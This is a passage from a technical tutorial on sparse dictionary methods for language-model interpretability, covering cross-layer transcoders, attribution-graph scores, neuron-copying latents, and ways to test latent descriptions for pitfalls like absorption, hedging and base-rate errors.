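| 36 separate transcoders | 36 | 36 | about 9.7 billion |
| One CLT | 36 | 666 | about 94 billion |

The CLT is more than ten times as large as the language model it describes. Its weights, gradients and Adam averages take up about 1.5 TB in 32-bit precision, so researchers have to split it across many GPUs. Draye and colleagues do this by storing some of the latents from every layer on each GPU. They trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B this way. Training used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s.

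Most of the arithmetic goes into multiplying decoders by latents that are zero. *Sparse decoding* avoids this by reading only the decoder directions of active latents, and it is faster once L0 is low enough. Draye and colleagues use JumpReLU, so their program monitors L0 during training and switches from ordinary to sparse decoding when L0 is low enough. Zhuo and colleagues fix the number of active latents, so they can use sparse decoding from the start. Sparse decoding and a better division of the decoder among 128 cards cut their time per batch of 8,192 tokens from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. At those speeds, a run of 3.2 billion tokens takes about 39 hours instead of 111.

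Few projects need to train their own CLT. Zhuo and colleagues released theirs for Qwen3-8B-Base, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. It also lists an EleutherAI library for training CLTs with few GPUs.

### Replacement and completeness scores

CLTs are mainly used to build *attribution graphs*, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced. A graph's nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the latents active on it and the output being explained. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Every layer and token position also has an error node for whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. Error nodes are not interpretable, so two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them.

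Both start from a matrix $A$, in which $A_{vu}$ is the share of node $v$'s total input that comes from node $u$, ignoring signs. The influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The *replacement score* is the share of the output's influence that begins at the prompt's tokens and not at an error node:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{te}$$

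where $t$ is the output node. The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{tv}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{tv}}$$

The sums cover the latents and the output itself, which has weight 1.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from latent P and 10% from an error node. P, in turn, gets 80% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

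The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. In a chain of five steps where error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Zhuo and colleagues measured scores close to these on Qwen3-8B-Base. Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which have far fewer layers. They tried to train on the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the usual training target.

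A high score means that latents carry most of the influence in the graph, but the model may still compute its answer by another route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. Suppose a feature at layer 1 causes a second feature at layer 2, which determines the output of layer 3. A CLT can let the layer 1 latent write directly to layer 3 and leave out the second latent. The prediction is the same and one latent fires instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours this circuit even though it omits a step the model uses. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

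### Sharing the budget of active latents across layers

The usual CLT recipe uses JumpReLU. TopK is the simplest alternative, but it gives every layer the same number $k$ of active latents, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank a token's latents from all $L$ layers together and keep the $L \times k$ highest. They score each latent by its value times the combined length of all its decoder directions, which measures how much it would add to the reconstructions in total.

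Suppose a two-layer model can use two latents per token, and the candidate latents score 5 and 4 at layer 1, and 1 and 0.5 at layer 2. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 5 and the 1, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 5 and the 4. The total number of active latents is the same for every token, so there is no threshold to estimate after training.

The team compared four designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. The TopK designs had a budget of 360 active latents per token, or 10 per layer on average. Training started with ten times that budget and reduced it over the first quarter of the run. The training text mixed ordinary pre-training documents, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples. A latent counted as dead if it had not fired over about 8.2 million tokens.

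| Design | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, after training | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

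Cross-Layer TopK had the lowest FVU of the designs in a usable form, and the highest graph scores over 100 prompts. Its average gain over Per-Layer TopK was only 0.57 points because FVU fell in 27 of the 36 layers but rose in the last nine, by as much as 2.2 points. With equal budgets, FVU was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK gave layer 16 about 14 latents and the last layer fewer than one. Someone studying how a model turns its final activations into words might therefore prefer equal budgets.

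Cross-Layer BatchTopK also shares its budget across all the tokens in a batch. It had the best FVU during training, but FVU rose by about two points once fixed thresholds replaced the batch selection. To set each latent's threshold, the team averaged the smallest value that survived selection in each batch, skipping batches in which the latent never fired. Latents tend to fire in bursts, so the average covers only batches in which the latent was unusually active. If a latent survives in three out of a thousand batches, with smallest values of 4, 5 and 6, its threshold becomes 5, although a value of 2 might have survived in an average batch. The thresholds end up too high, especially for rare latents, and L0 drops from 360 to 289.

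This failure may be specific to using one threshold per latent. A single threshold for all latents, as in the BatchTopK procedure for SAEs, averages over every batch and avoids that bias. The team could also have lowered the thresholds until L0 returned to 360.

JumpReLU training had a target L0 of 360 but ended at 452. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, so its slope shrinks as L0 approaches the target. L0 stops falling once removing another latent would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty. A larger coefficient would bring L0 closer to the target, but many latents die if L0 falls too fast, so the researcher has to search for a coefficient through repeated, compute-intensive runs.

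Dead latents account for only part of JumpReLU's poor result. The team trained Cross-Layer TopK at other sizes and found that doubling the width lowers FVU by about 11%, while doubling the number of active latents lowers it by about 9%. If dead latents act like missing ones, having 41% of latents dead instead of 3% would raise FVU from 27.1% to about 29.3%, which is less than half of the gap.

Zhuo and colleagues tuned the baselines themselves, and the one JumpReLU recipe they tested used the penalty from Gemma Scope 2 rather than Conerly and colleagues' tanh penalty. An expert in JumpReLU might have reached a lower L0 with fewer dead latents. The comparison with Per-Layer TopK is fairer because the two designs share all their settings, but the difference is half a point and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across random seeds. JumpReLU had the second-best replacement score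 despite the worst FVU, probably because its extra active latents gave influence more paths through the graph. Graph scores are therefore hard to compare at different values of L0.

### Latents that copy neurons

All these methods assume that an MLP block's own neurons are too polysemantic to use. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested that assumption on recent models, whose MLP blocks are *gated*. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

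$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \quad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth variant of the ReLU. When an activation is large, $g_i$ is nearly always positive, so the activation has the same sign as $u_i$. Large positive activations respond mainly to the direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$, and large negative ones to $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one per sign. Keeping only the *k* largest activations on each token turns the MLP block into a *sparsified MLP*, which works like a narrow transcoder but requires no training.

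They call a transcoder latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The cutoff is partly a matter of judgment, but in most transcoders these latents form a visibly separate cluster. The latents also behave like their neurons. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, if a latent's encoder similarity with its matching neuron was above 0.7, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly when the latent would fire. If the similarity was below 0.5, the prediction was not much better than chance.

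Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire often. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, with a cutoff of 0.6, they made up 9% of the features in one Gemma Scope 2 transcoder but 64% of its latent activations. In the 27B model, the shares were 37% and 83%. With a stricter cutoff of 0.7, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14% to 59% across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and was above half in seven of them. In the first half of Gemma 3 4B, the share was 22%.

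Neuron features are also the latents most likely to recur in a second training run with a different random seed. A latent recurs if the second run has a latent with similar encoder and decoder directions. The table gives results for TopK transcoders with *k* = 64 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Width | Recurring latents | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among recurring latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
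| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

More than 90% of neuron features recurred at both the smallest and largest widths. Among the other latents, about 9% recurred at the smallest width and 1% at the largest. Making the dictionary 32 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents.

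Short training may explain part of this. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, fewer than Gao and colleagues needed for convergence even in narrow SAEs, and many of the latents that were not neuron features still pointed close to their random starting directions. The result also depends on the activation function. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other recurring latents are, so it would be wrong to conclude that only neuron features are real.

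### Sparsified MLPs and transcoders as replacements

In Gemma 3 4B, simply dropping the MLP's weaker neurons gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Adding a trained matrix to correct the sparsified output gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but a higher FVU. Further corrections, such as a skip connection, improved FVU but not KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who ran these experiments, conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

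The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence while the transcoders were trained mainly on reconstruction. Karvonen's short KL finetune improved SAEs, so transcoders might also improve if they were trained partly on KL divergence.

A second test, which does not depend on that correction, compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP block's. The *Jacobian* is a matrix that describes how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. For small changes, at least, most of the transcoder's similarity to the block came from its copies of neurons.

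Transcoder latents that don't closely match neurons can still matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same subspace, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons cut it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call them artefacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, which suggests that they contribute once the 63 are gone.

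Transcoders have their clearest advantage with specific, rare concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 word pairs such as "social security" and found the single unit in the first six layers that best detects each pair. They checked whether the text that activates this unit most strongly contains the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and none of the neurons.

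This would not have shown up in a standard detection score, because neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, so an example with the pair outranked one without it 98.8% of the time. The advantage also depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for a *Matryoshka* version, which also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

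Transcoder latents are also easier to interpret than neurons when they fire weakly. The two were about equally interpretable at their strongest activations, but neurons were clearly less interpretable over the full range. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", the model used three polysemantic neurons at layer 22. The transcoder combined a few neurons at a time into latents that represented only "red".

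### Choosing by the question

| Question | First choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts does the model represent at this depth? | SAE on the residual stream | It doesn't show how the model computed them |
| What does this MLP block add, and in response to what? | Skip transcoder | The skip matrix does part of the work unseen |
| Which steps lead from this prompt to this output? | CLT | It can skip over real intermediate steps |
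| Which parts of a late MLP block cause a behaviour? | Neurons, split by sign, top 32 to 128 per token | Weaker activations mix several meanings |
| Where does the model detect a specific phrase? | Transcoder on an early layer | Some training methods miss most phrases |

Neurons need no dictionary training, so they are sensible to try first for any question about a late MLP block. If a few neurons explain the behaviour, a transcoder would probably learn copies of them. Training a transcoder is worthwhile when the neurons have mixed meanings or the concept is rare.

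Per-layer transcoders are also enough for some studies of whole circuits. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced every MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a TopK transcoder and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. A classifier given only summary statistics of each graph detected wrong arithmetic steps with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that didn't use graphs. On school maths problems, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.63.

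A CLT gives smaller graphs, but it takes far more compute to train and can leave out real steps. When a conclusion depends on an intermediate step, the researcher should also build the graph with per-layer transcoders and check whether the step appears in both graphs. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* supports both CLTs and per-layer transcoders. It can also set a latent to a chosen value and show how the model's output changes, which tests whether the step has the effect the graph predicts.

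## Interpreting a single latent without being misled

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if many of its latents don't represent what they seem to. Websites such as Neuronpedia show the texts on which each latent fires most strongly, along with a short description usually written by a language model. A reader might draw any of three conclusions from a description such as "words that start with S", and each needs different evidence.

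| Claim | Evidence for it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to X | It fires on new text with X and not on similar text without X, and most of its firings on ordinary text involve X | A "coffee" latent that also fires on "coffin" |
| The latent captures all of X | It fires on nearly every case in a sample of X gathered without using the latent | A "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short" |
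| The model uses the latent for X | Changing the latent's value changes what the model does with X | A "tennis" latent that, turned up slightly, produces soccer |

A latent can pass one test and fail another. For example, the Arabic latent described earlier supports the first and third claims but not the second.

### A procedure for one latent

1. Measure how often the latent fires on ordinary text. Then sort its firings by strength, divide them into at least four groups, and read several examples from each group before looking at any existing description.
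2. Write a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. "Words about coffee" and "the letters c-o-f-f" are different hypotheses, although both fit a list of sentences about coffee.
3. Write new text that should trigger the latent, and nearly identical text that should not.
4. Gather cases of the concept by another method, such as a keyword search or a classifier, and list the ones the latent misses. Note which other latents fire on them.
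5. Write down how the model's output should change if the latent is switched off or turned up. Then make the change and compare.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily people find meaning in a list of top examples. They took one neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and collected the sentences that activated it most in each of several datasets. Each list looked convincing on its own, but the patterns differed. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described a historical event, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

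The team then judged top-ten lists for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets.

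The effect may be smaller for sparse latents than for BERT's neurons, because a sparse latent is inactive on most text, while BERT's neurons respond to every sentence to some degree. But dictionaries with frozen random directions can also get high interpretability scores, as the next section describes. A researcher should collect examples from at least two kinds of text.

Top examples can also misrepresent the rest of the firings within one dataset. If a latent fires 10,000 times in a sample, the top 20 examples are 0.2% of its firings. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing the examples a language model uses to write a description. With only the strongest examples, the descriptions were concise and specific but often failed to cover the weaker firings. With examples drawn evenly from ten levels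 of strength, some descriptions became too broad to be useful. A person can avoid both problems by describing the strong and weak firings separately and checking whether the two descriptions agree.

The sample also has to suit the latent, because one that looks dead may fire only with more context. Over 10 million tokens of web text split into 256-token pieces, 15% of the latents in one Gemma 2 9B dictionary never fired. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used in training, only 5% never fired.

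### Words, contexts and concepts

You can't tell from sentences about coffee alone whether a latent responds to the drink or to the letters in the word. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested machine-written descriptions of latents in the open Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent, described as "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also fired on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings.

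A third latent had the description "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It did not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but it did fire after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". The texts "coffee", "poison", "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison" are enough for a first test of such a latent. It should fire on "coffee" and "cup of coffee" if it represents coffee, and on "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison" if it represents the phrase.

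A latent's firing rate can rule out a description before any other test. Ronge and colleagues found a latent described as discussions of climate change that fired on 96.67% of all tokens. They also found latents with descriptions such as "monetary values and financial information" that fired by far most strongly on the marker that opens every text. Dropping the first token of each text, as in training, removes those firings from the list of examples.

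Not every latent failed. One coffee latent fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose cases to illustrate problems and don't claim these cases are representative, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are.

Automatic scores can favour latents that track a word rather than one of its senses. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a GPT-2 latent that fires on "too" in both of its senses, "excessively" and "also". Its description scored 0.727 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the average for that dictionary was 0.230. A different training method produced one latent for each sense, with scores of 0.681 and 0.174. The merged latent probably scored highest because it is easy to predict that a latent will fire on one particular word.

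Researchers can also test a description by writing new text from it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write sentences to match each description, then measured whether the latent fired. For two layers of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default descriptions succeeded 21% and 28% of the time, while those it obtained from stronger language models succeeded 39% to 49% of the time.

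One latent in this study had the description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from that description did not activate it at all. The new description named the programming language Dart and a specific file from Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. A sentence written from it activated the latent at 135.5, well above the highest recorded value of 80.6. However, He and colleagues trained their system to write descriptions that produce strong activations. A description can do well on this kind of test by naming one reliable trigger, even if the latent also fires on many other things, so the researcher still has to check it against the whole range of examples.

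### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A latent can also miss cases of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the first letter of a word as the concept, so the correct answer is always known. A latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that trigger the latent.) But the latent did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word.

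A second latent, specific to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, switching the latent off had no significant effect, so that component had been carrying the information about the letter.

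This is absorption, which the sparsity penalty favours, as in the earlier example of French legal text. In a toy model, feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 1 was active on 5%, always together with feature 0. When both are active at strength 1, a single latent for their sum adds √2 ≈ 1.41 to an L1 penalty, compared with 2 for separate latents. The trained SAE learned the solution with the lower penalty, so the latent for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent and missed a fifth of the inputs where feature 0 was active.

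To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the activations and look for words that it classifies correctly but that don't activate the letter's own latents. For each such word, they find the latent whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter. They count the word as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and removing it has a clearly larger effect than removing any other latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates weakly.

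*Splitting* is less harmful if the parts make sense. In one dictionary, two latents represented "starts with L", one for lower-case and one for upper-case letters. You can test for splitting by giving a probe only the best latent for a concept, then the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, that latent probably represents part of the concept.

Some splits between latents are arbitrary. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an expert found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The description of the "state" latent was accurate, and the expert noticed the gap in the other latent only when reading the two lists side by side.

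*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of correlated features. Reconstruction error causes this merging, called *hedging*, which is worse in narrower dictionaries.

For example, suppose that hospitals and surgeons are perpendicular features with strength 1. In a sample of texts, 20% mention both, 30% only a hospital, and 10% only a surgeon. A dictionary with one latent and no biases could point it exactly at "hospital", for an average squared error of 0.30. But turning the direction 32 degrees towards "surgeon" lowers the error to 0.18. The latent then has these values:

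| Text mentions | Latent's value |
|---|---|
| a hospital and a surgeon | 1.38 |
| a hospital only | 0.85 |
| a surgeon only | 0.53 |

The strongest examples all contain both a surgeon and a hospital, the middle ones suggest that the latent represents hospitals, and only the weakest show that a surgeon alone is enough to activate it. An L0 that is too low can produce similar mixtures. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so changing the width is unlikely to fix both.

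| Failure | Sign in the examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Two latents divide the concept | Let a probe use both and see whether F1 rises |
| Absorption | The latent is silent on odd exceptions | Switch off the latent that fires there instead |
| Hedging | Weak firings on something that often accompanies the concept | Test the companion on its own |

### How language models score descriptions

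No one can follow this procedure for a million latents, so researchers automate the description and part of the testing. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, a language model reads 40 excerpts in which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. They estimated that this would cost $200 for a million latents. A second language model, the *scorer*, then receives the description and new excerpts.

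| Method | The scorer's task | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's value on every token | Correlation with the true values | Finding the strongest tokens |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt | Share of correct answers | Recognising the right kind of passage |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires | Share of correct answers | Recognising the right words |

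Simulation is the oldest method and needs the most computation. Suppose a latent's true values on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2, and a scorer using the latent's description predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the scorer missed one of the two firings. Researchers usually test simulation on a mixture of top examples and random text, which also gives strong firings extra weight.

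Detection requires only a yes or no for each excerpt, which makes it practical to test weaker firings too. Because the scorer doesn't have to find the token, a description of the general topic can score well even if the latent fires on one particular word. Fuzzing has the opposite weakness. The description "references to coffee" might pass a fuzzing test for the "coff" latent if most of the excerpts are about coffee. When a description scores high on fuzzing and much lower on detection, it probably identifies the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the latent.

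Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't ask a language model for an answer. *Embedding* scoring, the fastest method, uses a small model to turn text into vectors and measures how similar the description is to each excerpt. *Surprisal* scoring measures whether the description makes the excerpts easier for a language model to predict. It agreed least with the other scores.

### The base-rate problem

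Detection tests usually contain similar numbers of excerpts with and without a firing, whereas a typical latent is silent on nearly all ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, and its description matches 90% of those tokens and 2% of the rest. The precision of the description is the share of matching tokens on which the latent really fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

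Here $p$ is the share of test tokens on which the latent fires, $r$ is the share of those tokens that match the description, and $f$ is the share of the other tokens that match it.

| Test | Firing tokens | Of these, matching | Silent tokens | Of these, matching | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Ordinary text | 1,000 | 900 | 999,000 | 19,980 | 4.3% |

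The scorer is right 94% of the time on the balanced test, but on ordinary text the latent doesn't fire on about 96% of the tokens that match its description. The description is much too broad, like "coding syntax" for a latent that fires on Dart. To reach 50% precision, the description could match only about 0.09% of the tokens on which the latent doesn't fire.

A small balanced test can't detect this problem. If a description wrongly matches 2% of silent tokens, it makes one mistake on average in 50 silent examples and has a 36% chance of making none. A more efficient test is to collect 100 tokens from ordinary text that match the description and count how many the latent fires on. In this example the latent would fire on about four, compared with about fifty if the description had 50% precision.

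Precision also depends on whether we count tokens or excerpts, so a report of precision should state which. The same latent fires in up to 3% of 32-token excerpts. At 3%, a description that matches 90% of those excerpts and 2% of the others has a precision of about 60%.

### Descriptions that fit many latents

Even an accurate description may not identify which latent it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, knowing a latent's label left about as much uncertainty about which latent it was as a choice among seven equally likely latents.

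These figures exaggerate the problem for a single dictionary. The sample combines two models and many layers, and a model can represent plural nouns at several layers, so repeated labels can be correct. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, which suggests the sample concentrates on one topic. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to overlap at least as much but did not test any.

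The coffee study included a small test of whether descriptions distinguish latents within one layer. Layer 18 had five latents with descriptions related to coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each description, such as "WiFi" and "urban roast bar" for café culture. Only two of the five sets of terms activated their own latent most strongly. Latents on three different layers shared the description "references to coffee" but differed in when they fired and how they changed the model's output.

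Detection scores do not penalise overlap, because the scorer never has to distinguish one latent from another. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that does penalise it. For each latent, the researcher finds several others that fire on similar text. The scorer then compares the latent with each of these, using its description to judge which of two texts fits better, one on which only that latent fires and one on which only the other fires. A description that suits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, this needs roughly 32 times as many judgments as a single detection score. That is too many for a million latents but reasonable for the few on which a conclusion depends.

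McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of latents with the same description. This is too crude for most purposes, because an accurate description loses half its score if one other latent shares it.

### What experts found when they checked

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each latent came with 20 examples from four levels of activation strength, descriptions from three language models, and fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each description. In about two hours, each researcher made 138 to 168 judgments by hand, and a classifier extended them to the rest of the dictionary.

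Across the three results, 45% to 51% of the dictionary's latents were well explained. Another 43% to 46% fired on examples with no coherent pattern. The problem with those latents is in the dictionary, so a better prompt for the describing model would not help. For the rest, the descriptions had missed a shared spelling or topic, or two latents had divided a concept arbitrarily.

The overall percentages are rough. The team compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents that one author had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight, but the classifier's extensions scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

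On the reference set, a rule that used automatic scores and the similarity of latents instead of human judgment labelled 58% of the incoherent latents as well explained and identified only 10% as incoherent. The experts' results identified 67% to 87%. The rule may have failed partly because its cutoff was lenient, an average score of 0.35, when random guessing scores 0.5. A stricter cutoff would pass fewer incoherent latents but also reject more good ones.

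The order of reading mattered as well. One expert read the descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgments. In one case, the expert searched for the word "missing", found few matches and rejected the description. The expert then noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The other two experts formed a hypothesis from the examples first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to measure the effect, but reading the examples first takes no extra time.

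### Searching for a latent that matches a concept

Researchers often start with a concept and look for the latent that best predicts it, but that latent may predict it only by chance. If 32,768 latents were all unrelated to the concept, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes one way to control such errors. The method gives each latent an artificial copy, called a *knockoff*, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels. A classifier then receives both, and the researcher keeps a latent only if it is sufficiently more useful to the classifier than its copy. In a test on film-review sentiment, the method kept 129 of the 512 most active latents at one layer of Pythia-70M, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

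The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. A latent can fail because a similar latent already provides the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few. The guarantee also depends on a normal distribution approximating the latents well, which is doubtful for values that are mostly zero. For a single concept, a simpler precaution is to choose the latent using half of the labelled data and report its precision and recall on the other half. Neither method shows that the model uses the latent.

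### Switching a latent off and turning it up

Switching a latent off tests whether the model relied on it for a particular text, while turning it up tests whether its direction can push the output towards the concept it is thought to represent. A latent can pass the second test without passing the first, because raising it far above its normal values may produce an effect that those values never do.

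When a researcher switches a latent off, adding the dictionary's reconstruction error back ensures that only the latent's contribution changes. The measurement should match the claim. For the letter task, Chanin and colleagues used the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. The position of the change also matters, because attention can move information between tokens. After layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, it had already moved the information about the first letter to the last token of the prompt, so changes at the word itself had little effect after that layer.

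Removing a latent may have no effect even if the model uses it. In the addition study described earlier, removing some latents mattered only once others were gone. If several latents carry the same information, the researcher has to remove them together to see their effect.

For some latents, the effect on the output is easier to describe than the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words related to reputation, although its description from inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. To measure such effects, they generate text with and without the change and compute how much more likely the description becomes to a language model that has read the changed text:

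$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{description} \mid \text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Steering a latent very strongly can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only when the steering is equally strong. Paulo and colleagues measure this strength as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering. Steering a few unrelated latents in the same way, at the same KL divergence, is a useful control.

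The coffee study shows why the researcher should write down the prediction before changing a latent. If the description "references to coffee" is right, turning down that latent should not affect a sentence about a funeral. When Ronge and colleagues turned it down, the model completed such a sentence with "casket" instead of "coffin", as expected if the latent tracks the letters that "coffee" and "coffin" share. Another coffee latent passed its test, because turning it up changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

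Testing a latent at a single steering strength is not enough to show what it does. Turning up the only tennis latent at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the text did not mention tennis. At 2, the model wrote about tennis, then about other sports. Other latents needed coefficients of 10 or 15, and steering worked best in the middle layers. The study's examples come from a handful of prompts, so they don't give a success rate. A researcher who wants one should fix a range of strengths and a set of prompts in advance, then report every result.

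## Testing a whole dictionary against baselines

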